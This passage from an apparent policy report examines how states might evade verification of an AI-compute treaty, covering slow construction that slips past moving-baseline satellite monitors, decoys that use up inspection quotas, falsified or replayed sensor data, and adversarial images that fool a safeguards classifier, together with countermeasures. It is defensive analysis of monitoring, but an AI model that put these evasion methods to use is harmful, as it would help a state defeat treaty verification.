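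Talks on banning anti-satellite weapons failed. Many ordinary spacecraft could also serve as weapons, and the Soviets even wanted the Space Shuttle banned. Verifying a ban would have required inspecting satellites, which the United States considered too great a risk to its secrets. Civilian and military nuclear technology are also hard to tell apart, since the same plant can make fuel for a reactor or a bomb. But states accepted nuclear inspectors, partly because a nuclear plant reveals little about the rest of a country's forces.

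Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to resemble the satellites, but this is a forecast, because their evidence covers 24 weapons technologies and leaves out components such as microprocessors. Checking a limit on training is also a narrower task than determining whether an AI system is military. It might be possible with a power meter, without anyone reading the state's code, which would weaken their case.

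The meter is much less useful if the treaty allows some training and the verifier has to know how much took place. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) calculated how much hidden work could fit within a site's total energy use. The energy needed for each calculation varies so much that, in the worst case, a meter alone could not rule out hidden work equal to 116 per cent of the chips' normal capacity. The figure can exceed 100 because chips calculate faster at lower precision. In their tests, they hid at least 41 per cent.

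The limit fell to 5.9 per cent with the greatest access considered, which included rerunning the declared work and measuring the energy it used. To rerun the work, the verifier, or a computer that both sides trust, would need the state's code and data, which the state has strong reasons to keep secret.

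## Gradual or constant construction that hides a change

A verifier must notice a new building before questioning its purpose. Change detection finds new buildings by comparing images with a baseline. An inspected state can try to defeat the comparison by changing a site very slowly, or by keeping so much construction going that one more building doesn't stand out.

### How a monitor compares images

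IARPA, a research agency for the US intelligence services, funded SMART, the first large research programme to automate this across whole regions. SMART's software first aligns the images so that each pixel covers the same ground, and corrects for haze and for differences between cameras. Tall buildings are hard to align. If a satellite views a site at 20 degrees from vertical, the roof of a 30-metre building appears about 11 metres from its true position, which can look like new construction along one edge. Goldberg, Ratto and colleagues explain in *Automated Global-Scale Detection and Characterization of Anthropogenic Activity* that clouds, shadows and seasons also cause false changes.

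Simple programs measure change by comparing brightness across the aligned images. More recent ones learn what construction looks like over a series of images. *GeoWATCH for Detecting Heavy Construction in Heterogeneous Time Series of Satellite Images* (Crall, Greenwell and colleagues, 2024) describes one built for SMART. The program searches at 10 metres per pixel, then checks the candidates at 2 metres. For the wide search, it merges each sensor's images into one per year, which removes many temporary effects. It drops candidates smaller than 7,200 square metres, about the size of a football pitch.

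### A baseline that follows the site

Trees grow and cameras age, so a monitor that compared everything with a five-year-old image would flag much of a country. One solution is to let the baseline update itself. After each satellite pass, it moves a fraction a of the way towards the new observation. If the site changes by d per pass, then

next gap = (1 − a) × current gap + d.

The gap stops growing when it reaches d/a. At that point, the baseline moves as fast as the site does.

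Suppose a is 0.2 and the alarm sounds when the gap reaches 3 noise units, where one unit is the standard deviation of the gap at an unchanged site. On average, the gap then stays below the alarm threshold if the site changes by less than 0.6 units per pass. The table shows a site that changes by 0.59 units per pass.

| Pass | Total change (gap from a fixed baseline) | Gap from the moving baseline |
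|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.95 | 1.98 |
| 6 | 3.54 | 2.18 |
| 10 | 5.90 | 2.63 |
| 20 | 11.80 | 2.92 |
| 50 | 29.50 | 2.95 |

A fixed baseline reaches the alarm after about five passes. The moving one never does, although the site has changed by almost 30 units.

These averages exaggerate the weakness, because noise pushes some measurements above the alarm line. With an average gap of 2.95, almost half of the later passes would set off the alarm. A state that changed the site by 0.2 per pass would still set off about one alarm in 50 passes, during which the site would change by only 10 units in total. An unchanged site would set off about one alarm in 740 passes.

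Sentinel-2 provides a new image every 5 to 10 days, according to Goldberg and colleagues, so 50 passes take 8 to 16 months. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) gives 12 to 18 months as the typical time to build a data centre. At the slower Sentinel-2 rate, 30 units of change over 16 months is 0.6 units per pass. If the satellite returned only every three months, the same change would be more than 5 units per pass and would set off the alarm at once. More frequent images can therefore make a slow change harder to detect, unless the verifier also slows the updating.

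Real construction is rarely so smooth. Clearing a field or finishing a roof changes the image abruptly, so gradual change is more plausible where a state keeps extending an existing site. But a moving baseline also absorbs abrupt changes. After a sudden change of 10 units, the average gap stays above 3 for six passes, then drops below it. If nobody checks the alarm during those six passes, the cleared ground becomes part of the baseline before the building goes up. *From Land Clearing to Thermal Signatures*, by SynMax, which sells satellite monitoring, reports that land clearing reliably predicts a finished project, though the first structure can follow much later.

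### When everything keeps changing

Constant activity can hide a change by raising the alarm threshold, because many monitors set that threshold according to how much a site usually varies. If the standard deviation is 1 unit at a quiet site and 4 at a busy one, an alarm set at three standard deviations is triggered by a change of 3 units at the quiet site and 12 at the busy one. A new hall that changes the image by 8 units would therefore trigger the alarm only at the quiet site.

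Busy surroundings also produce alarms that are correct but useless. SMART's analysts marked more than 250 large construction sites in 400 square kilometres around Dubai between 2014 and 2021, or about 33 a year. The density was roughly four times that of the programme's larger collection of 28,500 sites. A perfect construction detector would have flagged all of the Dubai sites. *Monitoring Unplanned Construction Using Satellite Change Detection* (2026) distinguishes physical change from legal status, which an image alone does not show. A treaty verifier has the same problem, because a warehouse and a forbidden data centre both start as building sites.

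### Remedies and their false alarms

The simplest remedy is to keep a fixed reference image as well as the moving baseline. *Q-TRACE*, a system for detecting attacks on quantum communication links, uses both kinds of baseline. An attack that grows slowly enough can evade the moving baseline, but the fixed one "catch[es] it eventually", according to *Q-TRACE* (2026). However, harmless changes also add up against a fixed baseline. If ordinary plant growth changed every site by 0.05 units per pass, a fixed baseline would flag all of them after about 60 passes. Raising the threshold to allow for this would make the monitor less sensitive.

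A cumulative-sum test looks for small differences that persist. *Drift-Resilient Predictive Interference Management* (2026), a study of radio interference, gives the standard form:

new total = max(0, old total + gap − allowance).

The allowance, 0.3 in that study, makes random ups and downs cancel out, while a lasting gap keeps adding to the total. The alarm sounds when the total passes a limit, 10 in the same study. SAS's *XCHART Statement*, a guide to statistical software, recommends the method for lasting shifts of 0.5 to 2 standard deviations, which an ordinary threshold often misses.

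The table compares the two methods for a lasting gap of 1 noise unit. It assumes 1,000 sites, an image every ten days, and noise that is independent between passes.

| Alarm rule | Average passes to detect the gap | False alarms a year if no site changes |
|---|---|---|
| One pass above 3 units | 44 | 50 |
| Cumulative sum, limit 5 | 8 | 180 |
| Cumulative sum, limit 10 | 15 | 8 |

With a limit of 10, the cumulative sum beats the ordinary alarm on both counts, but it would take about three passes to flag a sudden change of 5 units, which the ordinary alarm would usually catch at once. It also works with a moving baseline. With an allowance of 0.3, it would eventually catch any drift of more than 0.06 units per pass, a tenth of the rate that the ordinary alarm allows.

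Satellite images will not fully meet the table's assumptions. A dry summer shifts readings from many passes in the same direction, and a cumulative sum adds these up as it would a lasting change. If readings stayed 0.5 units above normal, a compliant site would set off the alarm after about 50 passes.

Gradual changes can still be detected late. *A Change Dynamic Model for the Online Detection of Gradual Change* (2022) found that standard methods tended to date a gradual change to about its midpoint. A model that detected the beginning and end separately caught the beginning much sooner. This could let a verifier ask about a hall when only its foundation has been laid, rather than after it is finished.

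Comparing a site with similar ones can remove some seasonal alarms. If a drought turns every field in a province brown, the monitor can subtract the average change and look at what remains. This works only while most of the comparison sites are compliant and show little activity. If all of them are expanding, the average includes the change the monitor is looking for.

Analysts can also compare building schedules. Most data centres take 18 to 30 months from concept to commissioning, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, so a hall built over six years to avoid an alarm would look odd. But legitimate projects are delayed too. Tom's Hardware's *Analytics group signals possible delays* reported that about 40 per cent of AI data-centre sites might finish more than three months late. That estimate was based largely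 on satellite images, and the companies denied it.

### Egypt's exercises before the 1973 war

People also get used to repeated activity. On 6 October 1973, Egypt and Syria attacked Israel, and Egyptian troops crossed the Suez Canal. Egypt had practised the crossing in exercises, which Przybyło describes in *Egipskie przygotowania do forsowania Kanału Sueskiego podczas wojny Jom Kippur*. It had also called up and released reservists repeatedly that year, and it presented the final build-up as another exercise. Israel had partly mobilised in the spring against an attack that never came. Each exercise that ended quietly made the next one look more normal. (At Pokhran, by contrast, India kept the baseline the same by putting its equipment back every morning.)

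The main rival explanation is that Israeli leaders had already decided war was unlikely. Shalom (2024) recounts that they thought Egypt would not start a war it could not win, and that it could not win without the means to bomb deep inside Israel. In *The Yom Kippur War*, Segal, Ahn and Jalota (2012) apply the same explanation to the Americans. Both governments had ruled out total war, so they dismissed signs of a limited one as noise.

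The two explanations fit together, since the exercises gave an innocent reason for the troops and the existing belief made that reason convincing. But by 5 October, five of the six senior Israeli military intelligence analysts who covered Egypt and Syria thought war was certain or highly likely. Their agency's report that day listed many warning signs but judged war unlikely. So the analysts closest to the evidence had noticed that this build-up was different, and the failure was partly in what reached the government.

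Israel also had warnings that did not depend on reading troop movements. According to Brookings' *Enigma*, King Hussein of Jordan flew secretly to a guesthouse near Tel Aviv on 25 September and told Prime Minister Golda Meir that Syrian forces were in position to attack. Early on 6 October, a trusted agent warned that war would begin that day. The Israelis expected it at 6 pm, but it began at 2 pm, according to The Cairo Review's *Israel and the United States Did Not See the 1973 War Coming*.

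How much the exercises contributed to the 1973 surprise is unknown, because there is no way to observe what would have happened without them. The case still supports comparing a build-up with the record from before the exercises began, as well as with the most recent record. Gat (2024), in *Strategic Surprise—Always?*, argues that all the elements of the 1973 surprise recurred in Hamas's attack on 7 October 2023, even though the 1973 failure had preoccupied Israeli intelligence for decades.

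### Looking for new buildings during a boom

The data-centre boom creates background activity that an inspected state does not have to stage. *Most new data centers in the U.S. are coming to rural areas* (Seets and Radde, 2026) reports that the United States had more than 3,000 data centres in operation in February 2026 and over 1,500 in development, a figure that includes land companies have only set aside. SynMax's *Paper GWs vs. Real Progress* reported in January that 79 per cent of projects due in 2027 had not visibly begun clearing land. A monitor would therefore find far fewer building sites than announced projects.

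A forbidden site could still hide among a large amount of other construction. Axios reported that nearly 6 gigawatts of data-centre capacity opened in 2025 and that another 5 were under construction. A forbidden site of 100 MW, enough for roughly 100,000 H100-equivalents, would be 2 per cent of those 5 gigawatts. SynMax projected much more for 2026, up to 18.6 gigawatts. The two firms behind these figures may be counting different things, but a verifier would struggle to derive a normal rate of construction from either.

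Seets and Radde found that 67 per cent of planned American data centres were in rural areas, compared with 13 per cent of those in operation. A cleared field is easier to spot than a refitted building in a city, but the move to rural sites also makes a huge isolated hall with its own substation less suspicious than it was a few years ago.

The satellite surveys of 2026 are much better at following known sites than at finding new ones. SynMax checks more than 2,600 projects at over 680 locations each week, but such a list has to start with permits, announcements or a search. According to the FAS study, imagery is poorly suited to finding data centres from scratch. While looking for one of Meta's sites in an Ohio business park, Epoch AI's researchers found new Amazon and Microsoft sites there that they had not known about, even though nobody was hiding them. Archives can also lag, and *Assessing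 the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers* (2026) warns that some data centres may be too new to appear in the available images or maps.

According to the FAS study, automated detection of data centres is still mostly conceptual. Joshua Clymer's classifier and SMART's construction detector each handle part of the task, but a monitor would have to combine them and then tell permitted sites from forbidden ones. SMART's manager, Jack Cooper, told IARPA that automated searches of huge areas "won't ever be perfect", and that their purpose was to free analysts for harder questions.

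Construction can also continue after a data centre opens. The FAS study found signs of this at xAI's Colossus site in Memphis. Such additions are easy to miss if the monitor compares each image only with the previous one. Local residents could instead compare the site with xAI's permits, which covered 15 temporary gas turbines. In April 2025, photographs from a chartered plane showed 35. The company began removing the extra turbines after public complaints, and a satellite image from that October showed 12.

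## Decoy sites and false alarms that use up inspections

After a monitor flags a building, inspectors usually have to go inside to determine what it is, and they can make only a limited number of visits. A state can use up those visits by building decoys.

Suppose a monitor screens 20,000 buildings, 5 of which violate the treaty. The base rate, or share of buildings in violation, is 0.025 per cent. If the monitor flags 90 per cent of the violations and 1 per cent of the innocent buildings, it produces on average 4.5 correct flags and about 200 false ones. Only about 2.2 per cent of its flags are correct.

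If the state adds 100 decoys and the monitor flags 80 of them, the share of flags that are real falls from 2.2 to 1.6 per cent. This makes little difference, because inspectors already had hundreds of innocent buildings to work through. But if a better monitor wrongly flags only 0.05 per cent of innocent buildings, or about 10, the same 80 flagged decoys reduce the share from 31 to 5 per cent.

Decoys therefore do the most damage to an accurate monitor. To halve the share of flags that are real violations, a state has to double the number of flags, which takes about 256 decoys against the first monitor but only 18 against the second.

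The table shows what happens if inspectors can make 20 visits a year and choose flagged sites at random. Twenty is a realistic number because the 1987 treaty that eliminated American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles allowed each side 20 short-notice inspections a year at first, and fewer later.

| False-alarm rate | Flags | Real share | Violations found in a year | Chance of finding none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
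| 1% | 204 | 2.2% | 0.4 | 63% |
| 1%, with decoys | 284 | 1.6% | 0.3 | 72% |
| 0.05% | 14.5 | 31% | 4.5 | 0.001% |
| 0.05%, with decoys | 94.5 | 5% | 1.0 | 35% |

The decoys reduce the number of real sites the accurate monitor finds by almost four-fifths, though it still finds more than the other monitor does without decoys. The decoys also delay inspections. Visiting all 80 would take four years, longer than most data centres take to plan and build.

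### Why inspectors should be unpredictable

In 1962 Melvin Dresher, a mathematician at the RAND Corporation, worked out how an inspector should spread a few inspections over a longer period. Researchers call such problems inspection games. Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues (1996), in *Inspection games in arms control*, define one as a model of an inspector who checks whether someone is meeting a legal obligation. In this model, that person may want to break the obligation and will plan any violation strategically.

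The smallest version of Dresher's game has two periods and one inspection. The state can cheat once, and it can see whether the inspector has already used the inspection. The inspector scores +1 for catching a violation, −1 for missing one and 0 if the state complies. If the inspector always inspects in the same period, the state can cheat in the other without being caught.

The inspector does best by inspecting in the first period with a probability of one-third. If the state cheats at once, the inspector's average score is 1/3 − 2/3 = −1/3. If the state waits, there is a one-third chance that the inspection has already been used and it can cheat safely. Otherwise it faces certain inspection and complies. The average is again −1/3, so the state does equally well either way. The inspector favours the second period because an early visit leaves the state free to cheat afterwards.

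A state can use decoys to exploit this. If the inspector visits whenever an alarm sounds, the state can set one off in the first period and cheat safely in the second, which lowers the inspector's score to −1. An inspector who ignores alarms and keeps to the one-third rule gets back to −1/3 but loses any information from genuine alarms. The best policy is between these two and depends on how often the state builds decoys, but it must include some chance of not responding to an alarm.

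In 1966 the mathematician Michael Maschler showed that an inspector can do better by announcing a plan in advance and sticking to it. The inspector announces the odds of a visit but keeps the choice of site secret. Without a binding plan, an inspector who expects compliance is tempted to skip inspections, and a state that expects this is tempted to cheat. *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games* (Avenhaus and Okada, 1992) extended the idea to inspections that can raise false alarms. Avenhaus and Okada concluded that, under reasonable assumptions, the state's best response to an announced procedure is to comply.

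Whether a plan deters a state depends on the chance of getting caught, p. Cheating is a bad bet if

p × loss if caught > (1 − p) × gain if not caught.

With the accurate monitor and no decoys, inspectors have a 90 per cent chance of catching any given violation within the year, so a loss of just over a ninth of the gain is enough to deter the state. The decoys lower that chance to 19 per cent, and the loss then has to be more than four times the gain.

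*Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) also analyses cases in which the inspected side manipulates the data to conceal a violation. A state that builds decoys manipulates the data by adding suspicious readings rather than removing them.

These models are more useful for general guidance than for exact numbers. According to Avenhaus, a public transport company can use the theory to decide how much effort to put into ticket checks, but in arms control the theory mainly helps explain the problem. The company knows the fare and the fine, but nobody can say with much confidence what a government would gain from a secret data centre.

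### Quotas and abuse clauses

New START, the treaty that limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons from 2011 to 2026, allowed each side 18 inspections a year. Up to ten could be at bases with deployed weapons and up to eight at other sites, such as storage depots. At a missile base, the hosts told the inspectors how many warheads each missile carried, and the inspectors picked one missile to check. The hosts did not know in advance which missile the inspectors would pick, so a few visits could discourage false statements about many missiles.

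A quota of 18 inspections could cover about half of the roughly 35 declared sites that Russia had open to inspection. Inspectors could visit only sites on the treaty's lists, so decoys elsewhere could not use up the quota, but inspectors also could not enter a suspicious building that Russia had never declared. A treaty on hidden data centres would need to allow visits to undeclared sites, which would expose its inspections to decoys. A separate quota for those visits would at least protect the inspections of declared sites.

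The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, sets no annual limit on inspections of suspicious sites. Any member can request a "challenge inspection" anywhere in another member's territory, and the inspected state has no right to refuse. To prevent misuse, the treaty's 41-member Executive Council can stop a request within 12 hours if three-quarters of its members consider it "frivolous, abusive or clearly beyond the scope" of the treaty. After an inspection, the council can consider whether the requesting state abused the procedure and should pay part of the cost. The 1996 test-ban treaty, which has not entered into force, would also let members suspend an abuser's right to request inspections.

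Such clauses protect honest states from harassment, but a state could also use a decoy to lure a rival into requesting an inspection, show the inspectors an empty building and then complain of abuse. The council should therefore judge a request by the evidence available when the accuser made it, not by what the inspectors found. Nobody knows how the clause would work in practice, because no member requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years. Members may have held back partly because finding nothing would embarrass them.

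### Hiding the missiles but not their number

A country can use decoys without defeating a treaty. In the late 1970s the United States planned a system of decoys that Soviet satellites could still check. American planners had worried since the mid-1960s that missiles in fixed silos would become vulnerable, according to the Department of Defense's *ICBM Basing Options* (1980). DSIAC's *The MX/Peacekeeper and SICBM* describes their proposal to move 200 of the new MX missiles at random among 4,600 shelters spaced about a mile apart in Nevada and Utah. An attacker who destroyed 2,000 shelters would hit only about 87 missiles on average.

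The Soviet Union also needed to confirm that there were no more than 200 missiles. The plan gave each missile its own cluster of 23 shelters. Crews would assemble the missile where satellites could see it, bring it to its cluster along a special road and close the road behind it. They could also uncover openings in the shelter roofs so that satellites could see inside. The Soviet Union would know how many missiles there were, but not which shelter each one was in.

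Checking a random sample of clusters would have been enough to make cheating risky. If the United States had hidden an extra missile in 20 of the 200 clusters, opening five clusters would have had a 41 per cent chance of revealing at least one, and opening ten a 66 per cent chance. Crews could then have moved the missiles to hide their locations again.

Keeping the locations secret would have been harder. A missile is heavy and gives off heat, so the planners needed dummy loads that sensors would mistake for one, and vehicles that behaved the same way at full and empty shelters. President Reagan cancelled the plan in 1981 and the United States never built the shelters, so neither the secrecy nor the counting was fully tested. DSIAC writes that the evaluation of the concept found no negative features, while Warrior Maven, a military commentary site, calls the concept prohibitively expensive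 and unworkable.

### How many of China's silos are full?

China tried a cheaper version of the American shelter schemes. After studying them in the 1980s, it dug shallow holes disguised as missile silos, according to a 1992 history quoted in *Chinese ICBM Silos* (Lewis and Eveleth, 2021). A table in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) still lists possible decoy silos at two older missile brigades, each with five or six real ones.

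Lewis and Eveleth reported a much larger discovery of 120 silos under construction near Yumen in north-western China. They recognised the covers over the building sites because silo parts had been lying outside similar covers at a Chinese training area. The site spread over about 700 square miles, but a sharp satellite image covered only about 30, so they relied on coarser images taken almost daily. Other researchers soon found two more silo fields.

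Lewis leaned strongly towards the view that the silos were for a shell game, in which China would move a few missiles among many silos, while Eveleth was neutral. The silos were about three kilometres apart in a pattern that looked more like the American shelter plan than like China's other missile bases. China also had too few warheads to fill them all, an argument that War on the Rocks attributes to Lewis and James Acton.

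New START counted an empty silo towards its limit of 800 launchers and bombers, but not towards its separate limit of 700 deployed missiles and bombers. The United States has 50 empty silos alongside 400 loaded ones, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *STRATCOM Says China Has More ICBM Launchers Than The United States*. Warrior Maven argued that modern reconnaissance would defeat a shell game, but it oversimplified the treaty rules when it said that the START treaties counted every silo as a missile and that China would therefore gain nothing from empty silos in future arms talks.

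Public reconnaissance has not settled how many of China's new silos hold missiles either. The Federation of American Scientists pointed out that a 2022 Pentagon estimate of 300 Chinese launchers and 300 missiles would require about 160 of the new silos to be finished and loaded, but it had seen no sign of loading in satellite images. In December 2025 the Pentagon said China had probably loaded more than 100, an assessment that Gebara (2026) repeated in testimony to Congress the following April. Liang (2026) notes in *Beijing Fills Missile Silos, Claims Continuity* that this would be about a third of the new silos. Korda (2026) wrote in *The Pentagon’s (Slimmed Down) 2025 China Military Power Report* that his team still could not confirm the assessment from commercial images, though the Pentagon might be relying on human sources or intercepted communications.

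In July 2026, Kristensen, Korda and colleagues counted 320 silos in the three fields and assigned them 150 warheads, about half the number they expected China to deploy there eventually (*Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026*). They still listed the number of silos China would load among the main uncertainties. The Croatian newspaper Jutarnji list reported that a source directly connected to the Chinese state first discussed the project in public in September 2026, five years after its discovery (*FOTO Nakon godina nagađanja Kina prvi put priznala što drži u silosima*, 2026).

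China's motive does not reveal the number either. In *China's Nuclear Buildup*, Zhang (2026) argues that China is expanding its forces mainly so that enough of them would survive an American attack. Filling every silo would serve that purpose, but so would filling only some of them.

Outside analysts can therefore count the silos but not the missiles. A treaty that limited silos could rely largely on satellite images, while one that limited missiles would need inspectors, or silo lids opened on request. An AI treaty that limited chips would face the same problem, because a data hall may be empty. A state can also later fill a working silo or hall that it had used as a decoy, so a verifier cannot rule the site out after one visit.

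### What limits the use of decoys

A convincing decoy data centre can be expensive because it has to use real power to pass a check on electricity or heat. At 6 US cents a kilowatt-hour, imitating a 10 MW site costs about $5.3 million a year in electricity alone, and imitating 100 such sites would cost over $500 million a year.

A second sensor helps even if it catches only some decoys. Suppose a heat reading exposes three-quarters of the 80 flagged decoys in the opening example and rejects no real violations. Only 20 decoys would remain, and the share of the accurate monitor's flags that are real violations would rise from 5 to 13 per cent.

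Visits also expose decoys. Unlike a dummy tank, which has served its purpose once a pilot bombs it, a dummy data centre has to fool inspectors who go inside. If the state built all its decoys to the same design, a single visit might show the verifier how to recognise the rest, and the four-year delay in the example would then shrink to months. Varying the designs would prevent this but raise the cost.

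Decoys are also easier to notice when they use up more inspections. With the accurate monitor, about 17 of the year's 20 visits would be to decoys. The state would struggle to explain 17 halls that contained fans but no computers, and the verifier would have good reason to demand more inspections. With the less accurate monitor, only five or six visits would be to decoys, and the state could more easily pass them off as coincidence. A treaty can also ban deliberate deception outright.

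A cautious state would therefore prefer decoys with a genuine use, such as a cold store with more cooling than it needs or a half-finished commercial data centre. Inspectors could confirm that such a building was legitimate, but they could not prove that the state had meant it to attract them.

### When inspections find nothing

Inspections that find nothing can damage relations even when nobody has built a decoy. In 1993 the United States accused a Chinese cargo ship, the *Yinhe*, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. Inspectors searched it in Saudi Arabia and found none. China demanded an apology, but the United States refused, saying it had acted in good faith on its intelligence.

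Five years later, US intelligence agencies suspected that North Korea was hiding a nuclear plant underground at Kumchang-ri. North Korea first demanded $300 million for a visit, then agreed to one as the United States was promising more food aid. In May 1999 an American team found a large complex of empty tunnels, which the US government judged unsuitable for a reactor. There is no evidence that North Korea dug them as a decoy, but the false alarm still gave it something to bargain with. The team also learned little about the rest of the country from the empty tunnels. In 2010 North Korea showed visiting American scientists a uranium enrichment plant at Yongbyon.

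Empty inspections are weaker evidence of compliance when the monitor is less accurate or the state builds decoys. Suppose the verifier thinks it equally likely that a state has five hidden sites or none. With the accurate monitor and no decoys, a year of empty inspections practically rules out the five sites. With the less accurate monitor, it lowers their probability only from 50 to 39 per cent (0.63 ÷ 1.63). With the accurate monitor and decoys, the probability falls to 26 per cent, if honest and cheating states are equally likely to build decoys. Cheating states are probably more likely to build them, so finding decoys should raise the estimate.

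Governments are unlikely to reason this way after 20 embarrassing visits. Officials may stop approving requests, and analysts may start dismissing flags that deserve attention. The verifier may also raise the detection threshold to avoid more false alarms, which would help a cheating state even after the decoys were gone. An honest state also has reason to lose patience, since it has to open its buildings repeatedly to show that the flags were wrong.

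Making visits routine can reduce the damage. Baker notes that the IAEA investigates suspicious sites much more often in countries that have accepted the Additional Protocol, because doing so is politically much easier there. A verifier could also choose some of its 20 sites by lottery from all the candidates, flagged or not. A visit would then no longer amount to an accusation, and the state could not control the whole schedule with decoys. But a site drawn from all 20,000 buildings would almost certainly contain no violation, and each such visit leaves one fewer for the flagged sites.

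## False declarations and altered sensor data

Inspectors cannot stay at every site, so for most of the year a verifier depends on the state's declarations and on data from cameras and sensors at the site. A state that falsifies this information may never receive an inspection request. It could falsify the information at five points between the site and the monitor.

| Point | What could be false | What could expose it |
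|---|---|---|
| Declaration | A site's purpose, contents or output | Inspections, independent measurements |
| Scene | Whatever the camera or sensor is pointed at | Other kinds of sensor, surprise visits |
| Sensor | An instrument that someone has altered or swapped | Seals, examination of the equipment |
| Link | Data on the way to the verifier | Digital signatures |
| Stored file | Records in an archive or a supplier's database | Digital signatures, copies held elsewhere |

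A state's declaration is the easiest evidence to falsify because the state writes it. Syria's account of its river pumps failed only because inspectors could compare it with the pipes. Such comparisons are hard at powerful research reactors with attached radiochemical laboratories, which are a main route for diverting plutonium. The IAEA has few tools for checking operators' declarations at these sites, according to ORNL's *Data Analytics Methods for Verifying Nuclear Facility Operations*.

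*Data Security Challenges in the Integration of IIoT and AI* (El-Khatib and Madani, 2026) warns that someone could replace a sensor with one that gives false readings. Someone could also intercept the data on its way to the IAEA in Vienna. *Exploiting Internet of Things (IoT) Data Streams* (Plachinda and Reyes, 2022) points out that a state could use altered data to hide the diversion of nuclear material from the software that sorts the agency's incoming readings.

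### Faking some of a plant's instruments

Nuclear plants' own instruments record temperatures, flows and much else, but inspectors make little use of these readings, partly because the operator could have tampered with them. In *Machine Learning Approaches to Detect Safeguards-Relevant Activities and Spoofing*, Grimes, Otto and Wilson (2022) developed a program to recognise particular activities in plant data. They then used machine learning to estimate how hard it would be to hide those activities by faking readings if the verifier had authenticated only some of the instruments.

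Physics makes this kind of faking difficult. Suppose a reactor declared at 5 megawatts really runs at 8, and 100 kilograms of cooling water pass through it each second. The water warms by

temperature rise = power ÷ (flow × heat capacity),

which is about 12°C at 5 megawatts and 19°C at 8. If the water enters at 20°C, it leaves at 39°C. An operator who controls all the readings can simply report 32°C at the outlet. If the verifier has authenticated the flow meter and the outlet thermometer, the operator has to claim that the water entered at 27°C. Anyone who measures the river can then expose the lie.

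Real plants are noisier, and software does not always detect such contradictions. *AI-Driven Cybersecurity Testbed for Nuclear Infrastructure* (2025) tested detection on operating data from METL, a liquid-sodium test facility in Illinois. It measured performance by AUC, the chance that a detector rates a randomly chosen attack as more suspicious than a randomly chosen normal case. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect detection scores 1. Attacks coordinated across several sites were the easiest to detect, at 0.739. The hardest to detect, called "precision trust decay", scored 0.592, not much better than guessing. These were simulated cyberattacks rather than attempts to cheat on a treaty, but a verifier that relied on software alone would miss many falsified readings or raise many false alarms.

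### Stuxnet's recording of a normal day

Iran was the victim of the best-known real case of faked plant data. Stuxnet, a computer worm discovered in 2010 and widely attributed to the United States and Israel, attacked the centrifuge controllers at Natanz. Ralph Langner, a German security specialist who analyzed the code, found that one version recorded 21 seconds of normal readings, then replayed them in a loop while it closed valves to raise the pressure inside the centrifuges. The operators' screens would have shown a plant running normally.

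Another version of Stuxnet damaged centrifuges by changing their speed. In late 2009 and early 2010, IAEA cameras recorded workers removing roughly a tenth of the plant's machines, and Stuxnet is the likely cause. The cameras did not depend on the plant's control system, so false readings from that system could not hide the broken equipment from them.

Under a treaty, a plant's operator might replay old sensor readings, and would not need to break into the system to do so. Analysts can look for exact repetition, because real measurements contain random noise that never repeats exactly. A machine-learning model could avoid that repetition. *Destructive Cyber Operations and Machine Learning*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes how attackers could train a model on a plant's own data and use it to generate false readings.

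### False ship positions and jammed radar

A verifier could try to follow cable-laying ships through AIS, the radio system ships use to broadcast their positions, but AIS does not check whether those positions are true. In June 2021, AIS tracks showed the British destroyer HMS *Defender* and a Dutch frigate approaching Sevastopol, the Russian naval base in Crimea. A public webcam showed both ships in harbour at Odesa, about 300 kilometres away.

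A ship with a jammed GPS receiver can also broadcast a false position by accident. Naval News' *Russia’s Powerful Invisible Defenses Around Sevastopol Rendered Visible* says the AIS errors it found around Sevastopol may be a side effect of GPS jamming.

Interference has also affected radar satellite images of the same area. Armada International's *Deliberate Interference?* describes coloured strips in images from Europe's Sentinel-1A, whose radar operates at 5.405 gigahertz. The strips covered parts of Crimea, including Sevastopol, and analysts could not make out the ships in the harbour as they normally could.

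Satim, a company that analyses radar images, told Naval News that satellites using other frequencies did not seem to be affected. That could mean Russia was jamming only Sentinel-1's frequency band, or that the jammer was off when the other satellites passed. Sentinel-1 may not have been the target, since other radars use the same band.

Software can remove much of this interference. The European Space Agency (ESA, 2026) reports that its corrections have reduced contamination of Sentinel-1 data from 20 per cent to under 1 per cent since 2022, although persistent jamming remains in some areas. Interference also shows roughly where it comes from. Janes published a processed Sentinel image in which the Swedish Navy's coastal radars appeared at regular intervals along the shore. A state that jammed a satellite to protect a secret site would therefore risk revealing the site's location. The verifier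 would also know that an image was missing, whereas it would have no reason to recheck a successful forgery.

### Invisible changes to pictures of uranium cylinders

Enrichment plants store uranium hexafluoride, the compound they feed into centrifuges, in large steel cylinders. Software that found these cylinders in camera footage could save inspectors a lot of time. Public pictures of the cylinders are rare, so researchers at Sandia National Laboratories, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, made Limbo, a collection of real and computer-generated pictures of them. *Data Validation Experiments with a Computer-Generated Imagery Dataset for International Nuclear Safeguards* describes the collection.

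In *Deep Deception* (2023), Farley and Katinas attacked a highly accurate model using some of the Limbo images. They calculated adversarial examples with Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner's method. The model misclassified every altered image, although people could not see the changes. The attack also worked on images containing several target objects.

An earlier Sandia presentation, *Deep Deception* (Farley, Gastelum and Shead, 2022), applied the method to pictures of cooling towers. It showed that a nearly invisible change could make a model miss a real tower or detect one that was not there.

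An attacker who can alter the image file is a more serious threat than one who has to print a pattern, which may fail when the distance, weather or angle changes. An attacker with file access can calculate a new change for each image and test the finished file before passing it on. However, the Carlini and Wagner method needs a copy of the model, or at least a good substitute.

Anyone who can rewrite the file could also replace it with an old picture of the same room, which would fool people as well as software. After the Sandia alteration, any analyst who opens the image can still see the cylinder, so the invisible change is most useful to a cheat when the monitor discards most images before a person sees them.

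Farley and Katinas also demonstrated a way to detect the attack using a Fourier transform, which separates an image into patterns ranging from broad shading to tiny details. In an ordinary photograph, the broad patterns are the strongest. An attack can add unusual fine patterns that show up clearly after the transform, even when the picture looks normal.

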